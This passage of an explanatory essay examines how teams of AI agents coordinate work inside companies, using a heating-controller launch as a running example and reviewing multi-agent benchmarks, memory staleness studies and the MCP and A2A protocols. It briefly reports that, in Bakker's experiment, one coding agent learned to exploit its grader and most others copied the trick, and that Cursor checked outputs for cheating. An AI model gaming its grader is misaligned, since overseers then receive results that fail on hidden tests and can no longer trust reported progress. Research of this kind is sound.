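In the controller launch, price, battery life, delivery date and contract terms all constrain one another. A shared interface lets the legal agent read the engineering file without special software, but someone still has to notice that the file contradicts what is on the box. Klein and Wieczorek accept that their hourglass fails for tightly connected work, such as financial ledgers and safety-critical control. The hourglass suits tasks where suppliers mostly read information, or where mistakes are easy to reverse.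 Research and first drafts fit that description better than a launch does.

Klein and Wieczorek say they assume the condition on γ rather than derive it, and they leave a proper test to later work. Their formal account of when the hourglass fails mistakenly lets q grow in proportion to the number of suppliers in the whole system, although they define q as a fraction that cannot exceed 1. The error has little effect on the general point, since a constant q already produces the expensive second term. They offer two predictions that companies could check. Connecting one more supplier should cost about the same however many there are, and the cost of coordination per task should stay roughly stable as the system grows.

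Both authors disclose that they founded Mantix, which builds infrastructure for the kind of business they describe. Their interest is a reason to want the measurements before accepting the conclusion, particularly because their early evidence consists of anecdotes about how easily developers can connect new tools.

Klein and Wieczorek's forecast is also less one-sided than its title. They expect AI to enlarge firms where knowledge is stable, as in logistics, manufacturing and routine transactions. They base this on Oliver Williamson's 1967 model, in which a fixed share of control survives each layer of management. If 90 percent survives each layer, 59 percent is left after five layers. If AI raised the share to 98 percent, a hierarchy could have 26 layers and keep the same amount of control. But they expect firms to shrink in fields such as law, medicine and software, where knowledge changes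 so fast that an outside specialist with hundreds of clients can keep up more cheaply than an internal department. The manufacturer might then keep its factory and warehouses and buy much of its legal work.

They also expect a few enormous companies to run the protocols in the middle of the hourglass. If such a company controlled identity, prices and reputations, it could become the new centre. Liability would also encourage centralization, because a retailer left without controllers in November wants one solvent company to hold responsible. *Redrawing the AI Map* (2026) makes the related point that one organization may do a piece of work while another has to take responsibility for it.

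*Going Headless?* (2026) takes a more moderate position that fits the launch better. It concerns companies that sell complete AI products for fields such as accounting or law. Customers used to buy these bundles because assembling the parts themselves was too much trouble. If an agent can assemble them, customers will pay less for the parts that are easy to combine and continue to pay for the difficult ones. By the same reasoning, the manufacturer would buy the contract review and keep the decision about price and date.

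Markets might even replace managers in coordinating the agents within a single system. The Kempner Institute's *Building an Economy of AI Minds* reports an experiment in which agents bid for the chance to act and gained or lost virtual money based on what they contributed. The agents gradually developed specialized roles in tasks such as mathematics, finance and hardware design. Such a market needs a way to measure each contribution, but companies often can't tell how much one group, such as the lawyers, contributed to a successful launch.

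### What the dispute means for the forecast

The case for larger organizations is stronger where decisions are frequent, similar and well recorded, while the case for smaller ones is stronger where a buyer can easily check a piece of work and separate it from the rest. Much of what managers do in a large institution fits neither description. Early data on firms that use AI are inconclusive. Imas and colleagues cite research showing that new companies built around AI employ 25 percent fewer people than comparable start-ups and have fewer layers of management. They consider this consistent with AI that is competent but coordinates poorly. However, founders who choose to build a company around AI may prefer small teams anyway.

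Suleyman's forecast could come true in an economy of large companies or small ones. Either a head office full of agents or a protocol connecting forty small suppliers would have to find the conflict between the battery and the box. Company size in 2029 therefore shouldn't count as evidence for or against him. Changes in company size may also come late. Imas wrote on Substack (as aleximas) in November 2026 that the effects of AI would probably appear in wages before they appeared in market structure or employment.

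Imas and colleagues propose measuring coordination more directly by giving the same job to growing numbers of identical agents, each with a fixed amount of computing, and recording how output changes. Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether agents are getting better at coordinating or only more competent.

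## How a group of agents divides a job and combines the results

The result of Imas and colleagues' proposed test will depend on how the agents work together. Developers mostly use four arrangements: an orchestrator with workers, independent agents, equal agents that talk to each other, and layers of planners above workers. These arrangements suit different kinds of dependency between the parts of a job.

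### One job, from goal to repair

Suppose the manufacturer of the heating controller wants to sell it in five more countries and asks an orchestrator to prepare for this. The orchestrator could first split the job by country, so that one worker considers how the local radio rules, warranty and price fit together. Or it could split the job by subject, so that the worker on radio rules can look for a single version of the device that is legal everywhere. Either way, some dependencies stay within one agent's context window, and the orchestrator has to manage those between agents.

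Next, the orchestrator writes an assignment for each worker, with the task, the relevant documents and the format for the answer. The workers receive no other information about the job. If the assignment for France omits the eight-month battery life, that worker may approve a box that lists it as a year.

The workers then search, read and write in parallel, and each returns a short report, which may condense a hundred pages of reading into one. This saves space in the orchestrator's context window but leaves out most of what the worker learned. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) call this loss a "coordination tax" in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. A single agent avoids it because all its steps draw on one record.

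The orchestrator merges the five reports into a plan. Suppose one country permits only a weaker radio signal. The company can make a special version for that country or weaken the signal everywhere, and its choice affects the price and the text on all five boxes. No worker could see this problem, so the orchestrator has to notice it while merging.

Finally, it repairs the plan by sending new assignments to the workers whose results no longer hold. With n workers, r rounds and up to k steps per worker in each round, the workers make up to r·n·k calls to the model. For example, five workers taking 20 steps in each of three rounds make 300 calls. If it misses a contradiction, the workers run one fewer round, but the contradiction goes into the plan.

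More workers help only where the work can proceed in parallel. Chai (2026), in *Predictable Swarm Scaling*, represents a job as a graph of steps, in which a step can start only when the steps it builds on are finished. If W is the total work in hours and D the length of the longest chain of dependent steps, n equally fast agents need at least

max(W/n, D)

hours. For a job with 60 hours of work and a longest chain of 15 hours, four agents could at best finish in 15 hours, and forty agents could not finish sooner.

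Chai simulates groups in which a coordinator starts another agent on a ready step whenever an agent runs out of steps it can do. He scores the runs by both the share of steps finished and the value of the best finished step. The best step is what matters in a search, such as one for a good way to train a model, while a product launch depends on the share finished because one missing safety certificate can stop it.

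### Independent agents, equals and layers

Independent agents work without communicating, and a program or another agent collects their answers. This is enough when the parts of the job don't depend on each other, or when a company wants many attempts at one problem and can recognize the best. It doesn't work for parts that must be consistent with each other. For example, five agents could each prepare a sound launch for one country but use different prices for the same battery.

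Equal agents coordinate without a boss by posting to a shared forum or exchanging proposals until they agree. This works well for dependencies that nobody foresaw, since the agent that discovers the weaker radio signal can tell the others immediately. But every message takes up room in the context windows of the agents that read it.

Agents of equal rank also have trouble dividing work, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 30 agents came online at the same moment to build a game. Eighteen of them each created a separate line of work on the code and gave it the same name.

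Letting agents see each other's work can make this worse. Bakker (2026), in *Full Visibility Makes Agent Swarms Converge Prematurely*, put 32 coding agents on a hard optimization problem and varied only which agents could see each other's programs and scores. When every agent could see all the others, they copied the best program in view. More than half ended up on variants of one program in about half the time it took in a sparse network, where each agent saw three or six others. That program had led only narrowly, so small early differences may have decided the outcome.

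The fully visible groups then stopped improving on test cases the agents could not see. Once one agent learned to exploit the grader it worked with, nearly all the others copied the trick, and over 90 percent of the groups' late gains disappeared on the hidden cases. This happened in all four fully visible runs but in only one of 13 sparse ones. After the fully visible groups stalled, the sparse groups gained 5 to 16 times as much on the hidden cases. Each condition had only three or four runs, but a smaller set of runs with another model and problem showed the same pattern.

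Bakker's result showed that sharing every attempt harmed a search that needed variety. This complicates the argument that AI will coordinate well because copies of a model can share complete working notes. In the controller launch, however, every agent needs to know the battery life. A good arrangement would therefore share facts and decisions widely while keeping some attempts separate, and somebody has to decide what to share.

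Some systems extend the orchestrator into several layers. Lin, in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, describes one at Cursor, which makes AI programming tools. A planner splits the goal and delegates the parts, some to other planners that split them further, until workers receive pieces small enough to carry out. Planners never write code, so their context windows don't fill with detail, and workers never plan. Lin suspects that this efficient use of context is a better explanation than parallel work for why the system can grow. The system's weak point is that planners in different branches may unknowingly settle the same question in different ways.

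### When teams beat one agent

Kim and colleagues, from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, compared these arrangements while keeping the tools and instructions the same. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest being GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team: independent agents, agents working as equals, an orchestrator with workers, and a mixed form in which the workers could also message each other. Teams had at most four agents. Across six benchmarks, the researchers tested 260 of the 270 possible combinations of model, arrangement and benchmark, because one model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks.

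The members of each team shared a step limit roughly equal to the single agent's. The table gives the single agent's average success and the relative change from it for the worst and best teams.

| Test | One agent | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent, work of a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +57% (independent) | +80.8% (orchestrator) |
| BrowseComp-Plus, finding information across websites | 31.8% | −35% (independent) | +9.2% (equals) |
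| WorkBench, common office tasks | 62.9% | −11% (independent) | +5.6% (equals) |
| Terminal-Bench, system administration and similar work | 34.4% | −19.2% (orchestrator) | +1.7% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified, resolving reported software problems | 52.2% | −14.9% (independent) | −2.1% (mixed) |
| PlanCraft, making objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% (independent) | −39.1% (mixed) |

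The change averaged −0.3 percent across all tests and teams, but it varied hugely between tasks. The small differences on SWE-bench and Terminal-Bench mean little because each combination attempted only 20 tasks there.

The financial questions were easy to split. One agent could look at regulation and news, another at company filings and a third at operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. A single agent went through the same sources one after another and often ran out of steps before finishing.

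On PlanCraft, by contrast, teams did 39 to 70 percent worse than a single agent. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone to the crafting grid and made the wall. In a team, an orchestrator gave the recipe to one worker and the inventory to another, although looking up a recipe takes a moment and every agent could see the inventory. Only the third worker did anything necessary. The agents had a shared limit on steps, and they used up those steps on messages. The losses come from combining strictly sequential work with a fixed number of steps, so a company willing to pay for more steps might lose less, but it would still have no reason to use a team for such a job.

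Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks. Little room for improvement remained, while the overhead of coordination did not shrink. WorkBench is an exception, because teams of equal agents did slightly better there even though a single agent already succeeded on 62.9 percent of tasks. If the pattern holds, better models will make teams less useful on today's tasks, and the argument for teams will depend on jobs that are still too large for one agent.

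The most quoted number from the study is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times. This is an estimate, from the records of each run, of the extra computational work that coordination failures cause, not of the increase in wrong answers. The figure was 7.8 for equals, 5.1 for the mixed form and 4.4 for an orchestrator, which checks results before passing them on. Independent agents failed on 63.0 percent of tasks overall and single agents on 53.4 percent, a difference of a factor of about 1.2. The program that collected the independent agents' answers only joined them together, whereas most companies would at least compare them or take a vote.

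To perform as well as one agent, agents working independently needed 58 percent more tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Agents working as equals needed 263 percent more, an orchestrator with workers 285 percent more, and the mixed form 515 percent more. Kim and colleagues used such measurements to build a statistical model that picked the best arrangement for 87 percent of combinations not used to build it. The model explained only 37 percent of the variation in actual performance, so it is better at choosing a type of team than at predicting how well the team will do.

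### Newer models and larger teams

Kim and colleagues report that the ranking of arrangements stayed consistent on newer AI models they had not used to build their statistical model. Experiments from 2026 add evidence from bigger groups, though on different tasks.

In Anthropic's game-building test, groups of 10 to 80 agents had 12 hours to make a text-based fantasy game for the web. Each agent had its own computer and access to a forum and a shared store of code. To add something to the game, an agent proposed a change, which had to be merged with everyone else's. In the largest groups, agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 opened 876 proposals and those running on Claude Opus 4.6 opened 980, but both groups completed few of them. The proposals often conflicted, and the agents abandoned them.

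Agents running on two newer models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, merged most of their proposed changes, mainly because they rarely worked on the same files. The typical agent wrote nearly all the code in the files it worked on, so the high merge rate alone doesn't show that these agents coordinated well. Only Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes. Telling the agents which teams to form, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference, and the games were bad regardless of which model built them.

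This resembles the drift into independent work that Noam Brown of OpenAI described in trained groups. Imas and colleagues call it a local minimum, a state that training has trouble leaving because every small change makes the result worse. An agent that begins to cooperate has to spend time on messages and may run into conflicts before other agents have learned to respond usefully. To move agents out of this state, developers would need training tasks that no agent can finish alone.

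Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* argues that laboratories will have good reason to train agents to cooperate, because working in parallel saves a lot of time as jobs get longer. Yet developers often still set the agents' roles by hand. This kind of training is also spreading beyond the big laboratories. *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (kashif, mhassanch and colleagues, 2026) presents an example of training small agents to communicate that takes about five hours and costs roughly $50.

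*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured teams of agents building web applications and found that the number of tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. A company pays for the total number of tokens, which kept growing with team size even while use per agent was falling.

### More agents or more thinking

A company with a hard problem can also give a single agent more time instead of using more agents. The philosopher Toby Ord compared the two options by the number of tokens one agent would need to perform as well as the group. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, quotes his finding that using ten times as many agents helps only as much as giving a single agent three to five times as many tokens. The exponent of 0.48 to 0.68 that Imas and colleagues use comes from Ord's analysis.

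Call the exponent λ. If one agent needs T tokens for a job, then each of n agents needs

T / n^λ

tokens, and the whole group needs T · n^(1−λ). In Ord's example, four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as one agent but only half as many each. Since they ran at the same time, they could in theory finish in half the time. By the same formula, ten agents would finish three to five times sooner and use two to three times as many tokens. A hundred would finish 9 to 23 times sooner, for 4 to 11 times the tokens, if the relation still held at that size.

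On this evidence, the main reason to use a team is speed. Economists find a similar effect in human research, where doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the progress. They call this "stepping on toes". Ord had hoped that the exponent for agents would be lower, because a low value would make it harder for AI to speed up its own development.

Limits on context windows may shift the comparison back in favor of teams. In a later reply to a reader, Ord granted that the usual curves for single agents stop before the agent reaches the limit of its window, which is a million tokens for GPT-5.6 Sol. Beyond that limit, the agent has to compress its own notes, and he guessed that additional thinking would then help somewhat less. Lin describes the same difficulty from practice. On a long job, a single agent either focuses on the current piece and loses track of the whole, or keeps track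 of the whole and does the piece badly. An agent working alone on a large company's records would face this problem constantly.

### Three large runs

On 1 September 2026, OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Virani (2026), in *Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems*, they returned a solution 88 hours later, after about a century of combined agent time. If Ord's range held for so large a group, which is a big extrapolation, one agent would have needed between ten months and five years.

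People chose the problem, and mathematicians still dispute how far Tristan Buckmaster and others had guided OpenAI to its starting point. *OpenAI推理之父最新访谈！数学只是多智能体时代的开胃菜* (程, 2026), a Chinese account of an interview with Brown, reports that he estimated teamwork among the agents deserved at most a tenth of the credit for this particular run. He gave most of the credit to a single agent's ability to reason for a long time.

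Mollick and Naam nevertheless drew opposite conclusions from the autumn's swarms. In *The Dot and the Swarm*, Mollick (2026) admitted he was wrong to expect people to design organizations for agents, and now thinks that "organizing work is just one more thing AI can learn to do". In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of parallel agents will bring dramatic gains in ability. Brown's estimate fits Naam's view better, at least for mathematics. But the run is weak evidence about companies, because agents can try many approaches to a theorem at once and a failed attempt does no harm to the others.

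Anthropic's search for security flaws allowed a closer comparison between agents that cooperate and agents that don't. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same instructions, a shared forum and 15 open-source software projects, and asked them to review each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were new and valid. With the Mythos Preview model, the group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a section of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. The group therefore used about 100,000 tokens per flaw, and the independent agents about 310,000.

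Much of that difference came from where the agents looked. Anthropic had restricted the independent agents to the core code, and about half of the flaws the group found lay outside it. Within the core code, Anthropic judged the two methods comparable in cost. Only 12 flaws were found by both methods, so using them together is more useful than using either alone. The cooperating agents built tools and specialized in particular kinds of flaw, so they divided the labour without a boss. But an agent that missed a flaw did not spoil other agents' work, as a wrong battery figure would.

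Cursor's experiment involved many more dependencies. Its system of planners and workers had to rebuild SQLite, a widely used database program, using only the 835-page manual. The agents had no access to the internet, the original code or the tests Lin's team would use for grading. Those tests consist of millions of database queries with known answers.

Cursor ran an old and a new version of its system with the same models and the same amount of time. After four hours, the old version passed between 11 and 77 percent of the tests, depending on the models, and the new one passed between 73 and 85 percent. Every run of the new version eventually reached 100 percent. Since the models were the same, the improvement came from better coordination.

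Lin reports that agents in the old system, using the model Grok 4.5, saved 68,000 changes in two hours, roughly 70 times the new system's pace, and produced more than 70,000 conflicts before Cursor stopped the run. One file, which 1,173 agents had worked on, accounted for 7,771 of those conflicts. The new system had fewer than a thousand conflicts in four hours. Planners in the old system had also duplicated one another's work, so the program contained three packages for the same query language. With another set of models, both systems eventually passed every test, but the old one wrote 64,305 lines of code to do so and the new one 9,908.

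To get there, Cursor began requiring planners to make design decisions themselves and ensure that no two branches decide the same question. Planners now record those decisions in shared documents, and code that relies on a decision includes a reference to its document. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents, and the result reaches the dependent code through the references.

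At Cursor, worker agents had been overwriting each other's changes or giving up their own, so a neutral agent now resolves conflicts. Agents had also avoided changing central code even when it was wrong. Cursor now lets them change it and leave an explanation, which other agents find when their own parts stop working. Review agents use different information and models so that they are less likely to miss the same mistakes.

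Runs cost between $1,339 and $10,565. The most expensive run used GPT-5.5 for everything and spent $9,373 on workers. The cheapest used Opus 4.8 as the planner and Composer 2.5, an inexpensive model, for the workers, which cost $411. Planning accounted for about two-thirds of that run's cost but only a small fraction of its tokens. Fable 5 cost slightly less than Opus 4.8 as a planner, but its workers used several times as many tokens, which made the whole run substantially more expensive.

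Lin's team also ran Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 alone but graded those runs only informally, so the results show that one team of agents beat another, not that a team beat a single agent. Cursor also has a commercial interest in the results because it sells tools for programming with agents. However, the grading tests come from the SQLite project, and Cursor published the code from one of the runs.

The parts of SQLite that store data, read queries and plan how to answer them have to agree with one another. The agents managed these dependencies for hours without people carrying messages between them, which is one thing Suleyman's forecast requires. Before the run, Cursor's engineers chose the task, studied how the earlier system had failed and redesigned it. Afterward, they checked the finished programs for cheating.

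The project also had advantages that a company's departments lack. The manual described the finished product completely and did not change during the work. When one agent altered something central, the compiler, which turns code into a working program, gave an error for the parts that no longer fitted. A company gets no such error when its legal department approves a box that promises a year of battery life, and it may first hear of the mistake from a customer. The storage agents and the query agents also did not have conflicting goals, as departments do, so Cursor's neutral agent could settle a collision by finding code that worked for both.

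## How agents get the organization's information and reach its software

The agents that rebuilt SQLite for Cursor worked from one unchanging manual, but the manufacturer of the heating controller has its information spread across an order system, a customer database, contracts, email and its employees' memories, and these often conflict. To coordinate its departments, agents need current records, such as the stock of radio chips, and the reasons for past decisions, such as dropping a cheaper supplier. They need to know who decides what, because the production planner can move a shipment but only the head of sales can break a promise to a big retailer. They also need to know things nobody has written down, such as that one supplier's "two weeks" usually means three.

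### One changed delivery date

Suppose the chips arrive late, and the planner moves the first delivery to a French retailer from 2 to 16 November. The planner enters the new date in the order system, which is the company's system of record for orders (the database it treats as authoritative). Every copy of the old date elsewhere is now wrong, and the work of at least five agents depends on the delivery date.

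| Agent | What it uses the date for | How it could miss the change |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | Keeping the retailer informed | It reads a copy in the customer database |
| Legal | Working out the penalty for late delivery | It finds only the signed contract, with the old date |
| Finance | Forecasting the retailer's payment | It works from last week's report |
| Marketing | Starting the French adverts | It received a summary that said "on track for November" |
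| Customer service | Answering buyers | Its search returns an old message |

Agents could avoid some of these mistakes by checking the order system before every action. Checking won't help if the planner heard about the delay by phone and hasn't entered it yet. The order system could also notify the agents of each change, but somebody has to list in advance all the work that depends on a delivery date, and may well leave out the adverts.

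A notice may not be enough either. *STALE* (2026) tested AI assistants on 400 scenarios in which new information conflicted with something they had stored. Models that recognized a memory as outdated did not always act on the update, and they had particular trouble when one change made other stored facts wrong too. The new delivery date, for example, makes both the payment forecast and the advertising plan wrong.

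### Finding the current version

Agents often find company information by retrieval. A program compares the question with stored documents and messages and puts the most similar passages into the context window. But a question about the French order matches the message giving the old date about as well as the one giving the new date.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) measured this problem with 892 real facts that had changed over time, such as which team an athlete plays for. On the 468 facts reserved for testing, an ordinary similarity search put an outdated version first for 53 percent of questions. Putting the newer of the two best matches first raised the share of correct first results from 46 to 93 percent. However, the old version usually stayed among the results, and one of the two models that answered from them did worse with the fix than without it.

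A memory system can instead overwrite the old fact. With this method, the first result was correct 97 percent of the time when every statement used the full name of its subject. When later statements used short forms, the figure fell to 17 percent because the software could no longer link statements about the same thing. Matching short forms to full names by spelling raised it to 71 percent, and matching the names in the questions gave 83 percent. Employees use short forms all the time, and "order 4417", "the French order" and "the Lyon shipment" may all refer to the same delivery.

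Overwriting also erases the date 2 November, which the legal agent needs to calculate the penalty. Some systems therefore keep old facts and mark them as outdated. Murshed found that one of these systems, Graphiti, adds the marks but doesn't use them in its default search.

The newest message can also be wrong. A salesperson who hasn't heard about the delay may repeat the old date in an email the next day. *MMEnterprise-Bench* (2026), a test on company records, therefore defines the current value as the latest applicable correction, not the last mention. Links to sources help only partly. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) points out that a link from a stored note to its source stays correct even after a newer record replaces that source. An agent also has to look for the replacement.

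### Reading everything at once

Even the largest context windows are too small to replace searching. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) puts the window of GPT-5.6 Sol at about 790,000 words. In *Era by Eon*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a fictional firm with 250 customers and 3,506 recorded sales calls. If a transcript averages 3,000 words, the calls alone would fill that window 13 times. Long contexts are also expensive. Belcak and colleagues found that three openly available models cost 3.6 to 7 times as much per generated token with a window of 256,000 tokens as with one of 16,000.

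Models can fail to use information even when it fits in the context window. *LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. The leading commercial models were nearly perfect at finding a fact stated in the text, even at the longest length. They did far worse when they had to work out something's current state from a long series of changes, such as the number of coins in each pile after many moves. On three tasks of this kind, models such as GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 often did no better than crude guessing. An agent faces the same difficulty if it has only the messages about a shipment that production has moved six times.

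Yen and colleagues told the models not to rely on code, a restriction that few companies would impose. In Gruenbaum and colleagues' test, GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 8 of 27 questions about a firm's data without running code and 24 when it ran code. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1 without code and 22 with it. Agents should therefore leave calculations and tracking the current state of things to ordinary software wherever they can. A long context window is more useful for information that no database contains, such as the reasons for a delay.

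### What summaries lose

An agent usually writes a summary when it fills its context window or hands a job to another agent. OpenAI's programming agent Codex follows an instruction to include progress and key decisions, constraints and preferences, the remaining steps and any critical data. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the instruction.

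Such summaries lose very little on some kinds of work. Belcak and colleagues made Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol summarize their work and start afresh whenever the context reached a set limit of between 6,000 and 36,000 tokens. Across six benchmarks of long tasks, accuracy changed by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points. Even summarizing after every action lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a test of software repairs by only 2 points.

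Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, found much larger losses. He built 56 small text games with hidden rules that an agent could not work out in one attempt. He compared a single agent that played eight times and kept its full history with a chain of eight agents that played once each, each leaving the next a note of at most 300 characters. With all six models, the chain lost between 19 and 48 percent of what the single agent gained from experience. The designer's own notes stated all the rules within 300 characters, so the limit was not the main problem.

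Liu added two more conditions to find the cause. These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its loss was largest.

| What each new attempt starts from | Average score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one attempt | 1.65 |
| A note of the same length based on the full record | 3.47 |
| The full record, read by a new agent | 4.29 |
| The full history of the same agent | 4.24 |

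If R, C, F and M are the four scores from top to bottom, the total loss splits into three parts:

M − R = (M − F) + (F − C) + (C − R)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

In the worst cases, changing the agent caused no loss. Shortening the record once caused a loss of 0.82 points, and writing each note from the previous one caused a further loss of 1.82, or 70 percent of the total. Over all 56 games, the loss was 0.64 points, and notes based on the full record recovered 0.39 of it. Telling the agents to record their evidence or keep a structured list made little difference.

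Liu's explanation is that a note contains only what its writer has already understood. Suppose three agents in turn each handle one late delivery, and all three deliveries came through the same port. None has a reason to mention the port, so a fourth agent reading their notes cannot see the pattern.

The two studies' results probably differ because of what the agents could look up. A programming agent that forgets something can open the file again, while the agents in Liu's chain could not revisit an earlier game. Belcak and colleagues accept that summarizing a summary loses more information, and suggest giving agents a searchable record of everything they have done. Liu likewise recommends writing every summary from the original record. Systems with several layers of agents risk the same loss unless the top layer can consult the original records, because otherwise it works from summaries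 of summaries, as the heads of large companies do now.

Summaries also tend to keep facts and drop the conditions attached to them. In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) wrote 36 scenarios in which one agent passed on information with limits on its use, such as "for the scheduler only". They scored how well the limits survived on a scale from 0 (lost) to 1 (intact). The average was about 0.80 when summaries could be any length and 0.57 when they could be at most 25 words, while nearly all the facts survived in both cases. In the controller launch, purchasing might tell the sales agent that the chips are late because the supplier is close to bankruptcy, and that the retailer must not hear this. A short summary could easily mention that the supplier is close to bankruptcy but leave out the instruction not to tell the retailer.

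### Can copies of one model share everything they know?

Agents could avoid these losses if, as Imas and colleagues suggest, copies of one model can share their working notes "without lossy translation". Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like* makes the stronger claim that firms made of AI will perfectly preserve and share "every bit of tacit knowledge", though Patel was only 25 percent sure his picture was roughly right.

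Liu's results support the claim in a simple case. A new agent given the complete record did about as well as the agent that had been involved from the start, even though the record left out that agent's reasoning.

Unlike employees, copies of a model can also give each other their full internal state as well as text. This state is held in the key-value cache, the numbers a model computes and stores for every token it reads and then uses to write the next one. According to the survey *Beyond tokens* (2026), an agent that receives another agent's cache instead of a summary can continue as if it had read everything the sender had read. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) adds that copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, while different models generally need a translation step.

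Context windows still limit how much of this state agents can combine. Twenty agents that have each read 200,000 tokens hold 4 million between them, about four times what GPT-5.6 Sol can take in, so some information gets lost again. Caches are also expensive to send, and *KVMARK* (2026) describes a method that reduces the cost by keeping only 10 to 20 percent of their positions.

Companies will also use models from several suppliers. *Swarm Telepathy* (2026) presents a way to translate caches between different families of models, and reports that agents worked together better with compressed caches than with text summaries. This is progress, but learned translations are inexact, and even an exact copy would include any mistakes in the original. If the sales agent read the delivery date before the planner changed it, every agent that receives its cache will also have the old date, 2 November.

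### Connecting agents to software and to each other

An agent can look up the new date only if it can reach the order system. Developers increasingly make this connection with the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Anthropic introduced this shared interface in November 2024 to replace separate connectors for each pair of programs.

*The Convergence of Schema-Guided Dialogue Systems and the Model Context Protocol* (2026) describes the three parts of an MCP connection. The host is the application that runs the agent. A client inside the host maintains the connection to a server, which gives access to an outside program such as the order system. When the sales agent needs the delivery date, the client first gets a list of what the server offers, which can include functions the agent may run (called tools), data to read, and reusable instructions. The model picks the tool for looking up orders and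 supplies the number 4417. The client sends this request to the server, which queries the database and returns the record. The host then adds the record to the agent's context window.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in April 2025, connects agents with other agents, including those of other companies. For example, a sales agent might use it to ask the carrier's agent to speed up the French delivery. The sales agent first reads the other agent's "card", a published description of what that agent can do and how to contact it, and then sends the request in a message. The carrier's agent opens a task with a number and a status. It may pause the task to ask how many pallets there are, and then it returns a result, such as a confirmed arrival time. Neither agent sees the other's memory or tools. Competing companies will want that separation, but it means the messages must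 contain everything the carrier needs to know.

Both protocols now belong to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared software projects. Google handed over A2A in June 2025. *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of A2A, reports that Anthropic did the same with MCP that December, after OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted it. *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision* (2026) examines a revision dated 28 July 2026 that made the core of MCP stateless. A stateless server doesn't have to remember earlier requests, which makes it easier to run for many users, but the agent or its host has to keep track of the job.

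MCP was widely available in 2026. Gruenbaum and colleagues could model their fictional firm on the real MCP servers of products such as Salesforce, Zendesk, Jira and Slack, which cover sales, customer support, engineering and internal messages. Anthropic had counted more than 10,000 active public servers by December 2025. But a published server may have few users, and *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) treats publication and adoption as separate questions. There is less evidence on A2A. Google said in July 2025 that more than 150 organizations supported it, but that support could range from a public endorsement to daily use.

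### What a delivery date means

The protocols carry a date from one system to another, but they don't define what that date means. In the manufacturer's order system, "delivery date" may be the day the goods leave the factory, while in the retailer's it may be the day they reach the warehouse. The two companies' agents can then exchange "16 November" without an error message, and the retailer will expect the goods several days too early.

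Klein and Wieczorek describe the same problem in earlier attempts to link business software, where programs used the same field names with different meanings. Companies wrote translation rules by hand, and these broke whenever one of the systems changed. Klein and Wieczorek argue that language models can now translate between systems because the models can infer the data's intended meaning.

That is plausible where the evidence is in the data. An agent that compares past delivery dates with the carrier's receipts could discover that the goods always arrive three days later. It is harder where the meaning depends on a company's habits. One of Gruenbaum and colleagues' questions was about the sales a team expects to complete, which every company calculates in its own way, and the agents had to work out the method from an old report.

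Records in two systems may also conflict even when both systems use terms the same way. The fictional firm has 2,500 possible sales in Salesforce and copies of 2,464 of them in HubSpot, a rival product, and some copies show a different amount or closing date. An agent can detect these conflicts by comparing the two databases, but somebody with authority over both departments has to decide which database to treat as correct and which agents may correct the other one.

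### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Some of the information agents need is never recorded in a database. For example, the planner may suspect from a supplier's tone of voice that 16 November is too optimistic. The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the word "tacit" for knowledge that people cannot fully put into words. Tacit knowledge is an obstacle for agents as well as for people, because copying a model spreads only what at least one copy has learned.

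Brynjolfsson and Hitzig answered that AI can turn much local knowledge into data, and companies now record much more of what their employees do. They transcribe meetings, chat has replaced many corridor conversations, and software can log what happens on a screen. An agent with access to these records could learn things that aren't in any manual.

Gruenbaum and colleagues tested part of that idea with eight questions whose answers depended on facts missing from the obvious record. In one case, the contract database showed that a customer was owed no discount for poor service. But on a recorded call, a salesperson had promised five percentage points for every month with an urgent complaint, up to 15. The customer had made urgent complaints in four months, so the right answer was 15 percent. The best of 12 agents answered correctly in 18 of 24 attempts, but four of the six models never got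 more than 6 right. Two questions required choosing between similar records, such as three renewal offers of which the customer had signed one. The agents together got those two questions right once in 84 attempts.

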